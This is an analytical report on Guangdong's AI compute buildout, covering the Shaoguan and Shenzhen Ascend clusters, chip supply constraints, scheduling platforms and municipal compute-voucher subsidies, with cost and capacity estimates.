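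The third system is the Shaoguan cluster that opened on 9 July. According to China News Service, its 11,520 chips are in 30 supernodes, which are groups of cabinets whose chips are linked closely enough to work as one machine. That makes 384 chips per supernode, the same number as in Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which uses recent Ascend chips. Securities Times also tagged its story on the cluster with "Ascend 910C", so the chips are almost certainly 910Cs. The cluster's total capacity is 9,000 P, or 0.78 P per chip.

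China Telecom's Guangdong branch appears to run the July cluster. Liu Zhijun, a department head there, said the cluster is mainly used for research for now and will later handle large-scale inference (running finished models for users). IT Home, a technology news site, reported that engineers built and tested the system in 90 days.

Cailian Press reported in August that China Unicom uses only Chinese chips in the clusters it has deployed for itself in Shaoguan. The article doesn't name the chipmaker or give the number of chips.

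| System | Chips | Rated speed | Owner or operator | Stated use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen, March 2026 | Ascend 910C, over 10,000 | 11,000 P, no format given | not given | training large models, shared use by companies |
| Shaoguan, April 2026 | Zhenwu, 10,000 | not given | China Telecom | training and inference, including health care and materials |
| Shaoguan, July 2026 | Ascend, apparently 910C, 11,520 | 9,000 P in FP16 | apparently China Telecom | research, later inference |
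| China Unicom's own clusters, Shaoguan | Chinese, maker not given | not given | China Unicom | not given |

Of the six large clusters that 吴 counted in Shaoguan in October, only the Zhenwu and July clusters seem to have a publicly named chip. The July cluster accounts for 18% of the city's 51,000 P. If the Zhenwu chips are between the H20 and the 910C in speed, the two clusters together account for 21% to 33%. The chips in the remaining two-thirds or more of the capacity could be Chinese, American or a mixture.

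Liu also said that the July cluster was developed and produced in China. That may be true of these chips, but in October 2025 the analysis firm TechInsights found that key parts of the 910C came from TSMC in Taiwan and from Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea, according to a letter to the US commerce secretary from the House Select Committee on China (2025). Huawei could have used stockpiled foreign parts in 2026 or switched to Chinese ones.

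### Rated speed and useful work

A chip reaches its rated speed only while all its arithmetic units are busy, which never lasts long. One reason is that a model's chips have to read a large part of the model from memory to produce each token of text, and the arithmetic units sit idle during the read. The H20 has a seventh of the H100's rated speed but slightly faster memory, so it can match or even beat the H100 at some text generation. The H100 is far faster for training, which uses each number read from memory many times.

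Links between chips matter more as systems grow, because training a large model splits the work across thousands of chips that must keep exchanging results, and a slow connection leaves all of them idle. Supernodes reduce this problem, but a failure in one does more damage. In *WAIC 2026“超节点”密集登场 国产AI基础设施迈向系统级竞争时代* (杨, 2026), a report from the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Dong Longfei, a senior vice president at the chip maker Moore Threads, said that one bad chip in an ordinary eight-chip server does little harm, while in a supernode it can stop equipment worth more than 100 million yuan. The July cluster's 30 supernodes cost about 180 million yuan each, if the whole budget is divided among them.

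The cluster's backers admit that software is a weakness. A Nanfang Daily report on the July opening listed three long-standing problems with Chinese hardware: models are hard to adapt to it, it lacks specialized operators for new kinds of model, and very large training runs are unstable. An operator is a small program that carries out one mathematical step efficiently on a given chip. If the right one doesn't exist, engineers have to write it or use something slower. The cluster is partly a test site for fixing these problems, and its main assignment is to train a trillion-parameter model for writing code and acting as an agent.

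Even on mature hardware, Meta reported getting only about 40% of the rated speed when it trained Llama 3.1 in 2024 on up to 16,384 H100s. If the Shaoguan cluster did equally well, its 9,000 P would deliver 3,600 P of useful work. Matching the computation used to train the largest Llama 3.1 model would then take about four months of uninterrupted running, or eight months if the cluster reached only 20% of its rated speed.

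No independent measurement of an Ascend or Zhenwu system in Guangdong appears to be public. Global Times, citing a local newspaper, reported that the first phase in Shenzhen had a daily failure rate of 0.3 per 1,000, better than Meta's, and matched Google's training performance. The claim about failures is believable, since Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about 0.47 a day per 1,000 chips. But Shenzhen's first phase was much smaller, and the report doesn't define a failure. The comparison with Google can't be checked because the report doesn't specify a model, a chip or a number.

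A new chip rated in a lower-precision number format can also look faster than it will in the province's statistics. In July, Huawei showed a supernode of 1,024 Ascend 950 chips rated at 1 EFLOPS in FP8, an 8-bit format. That is about 1 P per chip, or about 0.5 P in FP16 at the usual two-to-one ratio, well below the older 910C. Buyers may still prefer the 950 because many models now run well in 8 bits or fewer, but Guangdong would need more 950s than 910Cs to reach a target set in FP16.

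### Can Chinese factories fill the plans?

The table shows how many chips each target would take if every chip were of one type, counting those already installed.

| Target | H200 | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950, at half its FP8 speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaoguan, 250 EFLOPS in 2027 | 250,000 | 320,000 | 510,000 |
| Province, 1,000 by 2028 | 1 million | 1.3 million | 2 million |
| Province, 2,500 by 2030 | 2.5 million | 3.2 million | 5.1 million |
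| Province, 4,000 by 2030 | 4 million | 5.1 million | 8.2 million |

The optimistic case is based on an estimate that Huawei's capacity to make the 910C would rise to "a few million" in 2026. Bloomberg reported that this estimate contributed to the White House's decision to allow H200 sales. If Huawei made three million a year from 2027 to 2030, Guangdong's firm target would require just over a quarter of that output. Other companies, including Alibaba, Cambricon and Moore Threads, would add to the supply.

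National statistics lend this some support. The official count of China's intelligent compute grew by 860 EFLOPS in the first seven months of 2026, equal to about 1.1 million 910Cs, while hardly any H200s were arriving legally. But the count doesn't specify a number format, and it may include smuggled chips or older ones that officials had missed.

John Moolenaar, the committee's chairman, argued the opposite in the December 2025 letter. He wrote that TSMC had made nearly three million chips for a Huawei shell company before US officials acted, and that Huawei must now rely on Chinese factories. He doubted that they could make the 910C at scale, "or even at all". SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, can't buy the best production machines, and the memory maker CXMT faces similar limits. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the Chinese government was rationing SMIC's capacity to put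 Huawei's orders first. Moolenaar also cited Huawei's next design, the 910D, which he described as less capable than the 910C.

Officials who favored H200 sales had a political reason to think Huawei strong, and Moolenaar, who opposed the sales, had one to think it weak. The TechInsights finding is the best evidence for his view because it comes from examining the chips. It also weakens the argument from national growth. A 910C contains two processor dies, so if Moolenaar's three million are dies, they could make about 1.5 million 910Cs. Much of the growth in early 2026 could therefore have come from a stockpile that Huawei can't replace.

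Supply seems to have been tight last summer, judging by prices. Zhou Zhifeng, a managing partner at the investment firm Qiming Venture Partners, told 杨 that some unspecified servers had gone from 3 million yuan to more than 10 million. The July cluster cost about 3.8 million yuan for every eight chips, so the steepest increases may have been in Nvidia machines. Zhou also expects a company like ByteDance to need about a million chips a year for inference alone within two or three years. His firm invests in chip makers and gains from such forecasts, but that demand would absorb much of Huawei's output under any estimate of that output.

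Domestic supply looks sufficient for Shaoguan's 2027 target, since 320,000 chips is a modest share of even a cautious estimate of national supply. The province's hoped-for 4,000 EFLOPS would be harder to supply. It would take more than 40% of Huawei's output from 2027 to 2030, assuming three million chips a year, and Guangdong is competing with every other hub for those chips.

### What the large tenants don't disclose

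Tencent, Alibaba and other internet companies account for much of the capacity on order in Shaoguan. Officials and operators report these orders in megawatts or buildings, and usually don't say who made the chips, how many there are or their rated speed. China Unicom is fitting out four buildings to customers' specifications but did not name the customers.

Tencent is among the companies that received H200s in August, but it has not said where it installed them. It's also unclear whether the ban on foreign chips applies when a private company puts its own servers in a building that a state-owned operator paid for. China Unicom's statement about Chinese chips covers only the clusters it deployed itself.

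The choice of chip could change the official totals considerably. Tencent's signed load of 250 megawatts would support roughly 160 EFLOPS of H200s, assuming cooling and other overhead add a fifth to the servers' power use. A 384-chip Huawei supernode draws about 560 kilowatts, so the same load would support only about 110 EFLOPS of 910Cs.

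## Who gets the compute: scheduling platforms, subsidies and vouchers

Internet companies such as Tencent can fill a data center with their own work. The rest of Guangdong's planned capacity needs smaller users, from universities to toy makers, who rent anywhere from a few chips to a few hundred. Officials hope to reach them with scheduling platforms, which find users a free machine, and with vouchers, which pay part of the bill. Shenzhen offers the highest rate, covering half the cost of a contract, up to 10 million yuan a year for each user. Shenzhen's official guides don't show how much the city has paid.

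Guangdong had more than 70 EFLOPS of intelligent compute in September 2026, according to Southern Metropolis Daily's *七地探路，真金白银，广东怎么把“算力”卖全球？* (2026). This is the closest figure to a current provincial count, but the newspaper doesn't give its number format. The November plan calls for 1,000 EFLOPS by 2028, about 14 times as much. In September the newspaper still gave 2030 as the target year for reaching 1,000.

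### How a scheduling platform works

An operator first lists the type and number of its chips, their memory, the network between them, the free hours and the price. The platform also needs live reports from the operator's system, or it will offer chips that are already busy. A user then submits a job, which consists of a program, its data, the number of chips it needs and perhaps a deadline or a price limit. The platform looks for a site that fits, reserves the chips and sends the program there.

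The user's data also has to be sent to the site. Moving 100 terabytes takes about 22 hours at 10 gigabits per second and a little over half an hour at 400 gigabits per second, so a cheap site with a slow connection may be useless for a short job. While the job runs, a meter at the site records how many chips it uses and for how long. The platform bills the user from that record, pays the operator and may keep a commission.

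In *智能算力服务研究报告* (2026), the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, describes services that pool different processors behind a single interface and charge for measured use. The institute lists scattered and mismatched hardware, network bottlenecks and poor matching of supply to demand as the industry's main constraints. Simpler platforms only list capacity and leave suppliers and users to sign a contract, though both kinds can advertise a large total capacity.

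Mixed chips make it harder for a scheduling platform to match jobs to computing capacity. A program written for Nvidia's software won't run on Huawei's Ascend chips until engineers adapt it, so 1 P of one can't simply replace 1 P of the other, even though official totals add them together. Splitting a single training run across both is harder still, because the fast chips have to wait for the slow ones. If a 1 P chip and a 0.5 P chip get equal shares of the work, the pair delivers 1 P instead of 1.5 P. Uneven shares reduce the loss but complicate the software. It is usually more practical to send the whole job to one type of chip, which in effect divides the pool into smaller ones.

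Guangzhou's AI plan of March 2026 lists dynamic scheduling across different chips among the technologies that need a breakthrough, according to GMT8 Press' *Guangzhou* (2026). The November compute plan calls for research on automatically moving programs to Chinese chips.

### The platforms so far

The provincial platform promised in April has not been built yet. The November plan does not name an operator for it or list any computing capacity connected to it.

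Guangdong has proposed "compute banks" and "compute supermarkets" as two ways to trade capacity. According to an analysis by the brokerage GF Securities, quoted by Huanqiu, a compute bank takes in idle capacity as a bank takes deposits and lends it out at other hours, while a compute supermarket is more like an online shop. The brokerage also warned that adding supply does not by itself improve the match with demand.

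Yicai reported that Shaoguan launched a public compute platform for the whole Greater Bay Area on 12 June 2026. This may have been a relaunch, because Newsgd's *Shaoguan launches multiple data infrastructure projects* reports that a platform with the same description was launched at an earlier conference, when the city had room for 120,000 racks. Neither report gives the platform's operator, connected capacity or usage. The platform includes a "Token factory" for selling model output. Southern Metropolis Daily reported that it offers several products but gave no sales figures.

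The largest published capacity belongs to a platform in Hetao, a zone on Shenzhen's border with Hong Kong. The platform can schedule more than 42,000 P, although Hetao has built only about 4,680 P. The larger figure equals 60% of the province's total, so either the platform lists a large share of Guangdong's machines or many of the machines it lists are elsewhere in China. Schedulable capacity is also easy to count twice, because an operator can list the same server in several places. The newspaper's account omits the platform's operator and the hours sold.

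A draft plan from Guangzhou's science and technology bureau (广州市科技局), *广州市促进人工智能产业链高质量发展行动方案（2024—2026年）*, proposed a single citywide compute platform that an alliance of local compute companies would help build. The draft sets no capacity target for the platform, and no usage figures appear to have been published since.

### Money for builders

The same Guangzhou draft offered up to 10 million yuan for each new site with more than 500 P of intelligent compute. The money would come as interest subsidies or public investment rather than a grant. At the price of Shaoguan's July cluster, 500 P costs about 305 million yuan, so the city would cover at most about 3%. A subsidy that small would hardly affect a builder's decision to build, though it might influence the choice of district.

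It is unclear whether Guangzhou adopted the offer. The city issued an AI plan in March 2026, but GMT8 Press covered the plan's research goals and did not mention the 10 million yuan.

Other public money for builders is hard to identify. Shenzhen's industry bureau includes "compute support" among the fields it funds under its 2026 rules, with expert review, audits and site visits. The province's fund for AI and robotics, which runs to the end of 2027, pays for uses such as research equipment at innovation centers, up to 50 million yuan each. Jiemian's *Guangdong offers subsidies of up to 50m yuan for AI, robotics innovation* (2025) does not list data centers among the fund's uses.

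### Shenzhen's vouchers

Companies, universities and research institutes registered in Shenzhen can apply for vouchers worth up to 50% of a compute contract, or 60% for companies less than a year old. Applicants must spend at least 500,000 yuan a year, and the vouchers are capped at 10 million yuan. These rules come from 深圳市科技创新局 (2025), the city science and technology innovation bureau's guide for its second round of 2025. The bureau kept the same rates and cap in its guide to paying out vouchers in 2026.

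The vouchers cover training, including fine-tuning, but cover inference only when it is used to test the interim results of training. They don't cover the chips a company rents to answer its customers' questions.

A user signs a contract with an approved supplier and then applies to the bureau, which has 60 working days to decide. The user pays its own share of the bill, and the supplier claims the rest from the city once the work is finished, under 深圳市科技创新局 (2026). This helps a young company that is short of cash, because it never has to advance the subsidized half. The supplier carries that cost instead and waits up to another 60 working days for a decision.

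Suppliers need a telecom license, at least 300 P in FP16 and a system that logs usage, according to the Shenzhen bureau's guide for suppliers (深圳市科技创新局, 2025). They must operate through a Shenzhen company or branch, but the guide does not require their machines to be in the city. A supplier can't claim vouchers as a user or redeem them from a company it has ownership ties with, which makes it harder for two related firms to invent a contract and split the subsidy.

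The bureau's checklist, 深圳市科技创新局's *2026年度深圳市训力券形式审查要点* (2026), allows a project to combine the voucher with other public money for compute, as long as the other money covers no more than 50% of the contract. On a literal reading, a company that gets 40% from another public source and 50% from the city would pay only 10% itself, though officials may apply the rule more strictly.

This paperwork also gives the city an unusual record of who trained what in subsidized projects, and on how much compute. The contract has to describe the training, the supplier keeps logs, the user consents to an audit, and the claim for payment must include interim results. These requirements are meant to stop fraud. Projects that raise research ethics or safety questions need any approvals that national rules already require, but the guides set no test for the model itself.

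### Vouchers elsewhere in the province

Guangdong promised vouchers in its April action plan but does not appear to have set up a province-wide scheme. Cities and districts set their own terms. The Baiyun terms below come from Baiyun District's *Baiyun unveils new policy to support AI industry* (2026), the Shantou terms from the city's draft measures (2026), and those for Nansha, Zhuhai, Huizhou and Shaoguan from Southern Metropolis Daily.

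| Place | Share of cost | Yearly cap per user | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen | 50%, or 60% for firms under a year old | 10 million yuan | spending of at least 500,000 yuan, approved supplier |
| Guangzhou, 2024 draft | not given | 3 million yuan | industrial and software firms, unrelated supplier |
| Baiyun, Guangzhou | 10%, or 15% for one-person firms and small AI start-ups | 10 million yuan, perhaps for the whole district | spending above 1 million yuan for the 10% rate |
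| Nansha, Guangzhou | up to 40% | not given | none given |
| Zhuhai | not given | 2 million yuan | no application needed |
| Zhongkai, Huizhou | 15% | 2 million yuan | none given |
| Shaoguan | 12 yuan per standard rack per day | 3 million yuan for large-model work | local compute only |
| Shantou, 2026 draft | up to 40% | 1 million yuan | AI toys, short dramas and digital workers |

A three-year-old company that spends 4 million yuan a year renting chips to train a model would get a voucher worth up to 2 million yuan in Shenzhen, or 400,000 in Baiyun. If half of that spending went on serving customers instead, the Shenzhen voucher would fall to 1 million. A smaller company that spends 600,000 yuan could get 300,000 in Shenzhen. In Baiyun it would get 90,000 if it counts as a small start-up and small start-ups are exempt from the minimum. Otherwise it would get nothing.

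Shaoguan's voucher is based on racks instead of the bill. A standard rack running constantly at 2.5 kilowatts uses 60 kilowatt-hours a day, so a voucher of 12 yuan per rack per day is worth 0.20 yuan per kilowatt-hour, nearly twice the city's price advantage over the Pearl River Delta. Tencent's signed load of 250 megawatts equals 100,000 standard racks, which would earn about 440 million yuan a year at the full rate. It is unclear from the newspaper's summary whether the cap of 3 million yuan also applies to rack payments. If it does, the voucher makes almost no difference to a tenant of that size, and the claim that vouchers bring Shaoguan's costs level with those of the western clusters holds only for small users.

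Few of the schemes have a published budget. Guangzhou's draft allowed up to 100 million yuan a year, enough to pay 33 companies the maximum amount. Shenzhen's payments depend on the city's research fund, and the guides give no separate total for vouchers. Outside Guangdong, 北京经济技术开发区's *经开区2026年上半年“算力券”办事指南* (2026) describes a Beijing development zone's scheme, which has the same budget as Guangzhou's draft but a cap of 20 million yuan per user, so five large users could use up the budget.

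### Who has been paid?

Shenzhen has been processing claims. 深圳市科技创新局 (2025) opened a third payout round that year for work finished by the end of September, and another round opened in March 2026. The bureau's procedure includes posting proposed awards for public comment, and those lists should show who received what. The guides contain no amounts or names, and a citywide total is hard to find. The accounts of the other schemes give rates and caps but no payments.

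Without those records, the argument for vouchers is mostly about cost. Eight chips in Shaoguan's July cluster cost about 3.8 million yuan, far more than most start-ups can afford, so start-ups have to rent. China Unicom's fifth building in Shaoguan has some smaller customers, which shows there is some demand for renting, but it's unknown whether vouchers brought them there.

Shenzhen's rules have become less suited to small firms. In the first round, 深圳市科技创新局 (2024) allowed small and medium-sized companies up to 3 million yuan a year and larger ones up to 2 million, with no general minimum. A year later, it set a single cap of 10 million yuan for everyone and a minimum of 500,000. At an assumed rent of 15 yuan per chip-hour, 500,000 yuan pays for an eight-chip server for almost six months. A team that needs the same server for one month to adapt an existing model would spend about 86,000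 yuan and get no help. Applicants must also supply audited accounts, tax certificates, and proof that the project leader and two colleagues work full-time in Shenzhen.

The dates in the rules also support the objection that vouchers reward spending that would have happened anyway. The second application round of 2025 opened on 10 October and accepted contracts signed as early as 9 December 2024, so a company could get a voucher for a contract it had signed ten months earlier. Some of these companies probably signed because they expected a voucher, since the scheme already existed. But nothing in the application tests this, and a large company spending 20 million yuan on training is the least likely to have needed the money.

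The case for subsidizing users is even weaker when good chips are scarce, as they seem to have been in 2026. In the short run, a subsidy shifts chips toward users with vouchers without adding to the supply, and suppliers can keep part of the money by charging more.

Idle sites are a bigger worry in Shaoguan than in Shenzhen. Shenzhen pays for completed work documented in logs, while Shaoguan pays the same daily rate for a busy rack as for a nearly idle one, at least according to the published summary. If Shaoguan does this on a large scale, the number of occupied racks could rise without much more computing.

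### Selling compute abroad

On 14 September 2026, officials presented incentives for selling compute to foreign customers in seven pilot areas: Guangzhou, Shenzhen, Zhuhai, Shantou, Shaoguan, Huizhou and Hengqin, a zone next to Macao. Many of these incentives were the ordinary vouchers in the table above. As reported, the vouchers in Zhuhai, Huizhou and Shaoguan have no condition about foreign customers. Qianhai, a zone in Shenzhen, does have a specific incentive of up to 300,000 yuan a year toward a dedicated cross-border data line.

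The province is also encouraging software companies to build data centers in countries in China's Belt and Road program and to sell "Guangdong computing power" from there, according to GMT8 Press' *Guangdong* (2026). This could bring in revenue, but it wouldn't increase the use of data centers in Guangdong.

Shantou, a port in eastern Guangdong where international cables come ashore, has gone furthest. Its draft offers compute companies 13 yuan a day per standard rack if they serve foreign users from high-power racks in a special data zone. Because this money goes to the supplier, it is closer to a builder's subsidy than to a user's voucher. Local companies can also recover up to 30% of the cost of buying or developing a model for export and up to 40% of the computing cost of products such as talking toys, each capped at 1 million yuan a year. Part of the money comes from Shenzhen, which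 has a duty to assist Shantou. If claims exceed the budget, everyone gets proportionally less.

Shantou is also the only place covered here with a usage figure. Southern Metropolis Daily reported that more than 130 companies there have approval to sell tokens abroad, and that they handle 50 billion "calls" a day. "Calls" must mean tokens, since 50 billion requests would be about six a day for every person on Earth. The newspaper put prices at 30% to 50% below those of the main foreign platforms, but did not make clear whether that was before or after subsidies.

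Producing 50 billion tokens a day takes little computing capacity. A language model needs about two operations per token for each parameter it uses, so a model using 40 billion parameters at a time would need 46 P at full rated speed. At a more realistic 10% of rated speed, it would need about 460 P, or roughly 600 Ascend 910C chips. At an assumed price of 2 yuan per million tokens, sales would come to about 100,000 yuan a day.
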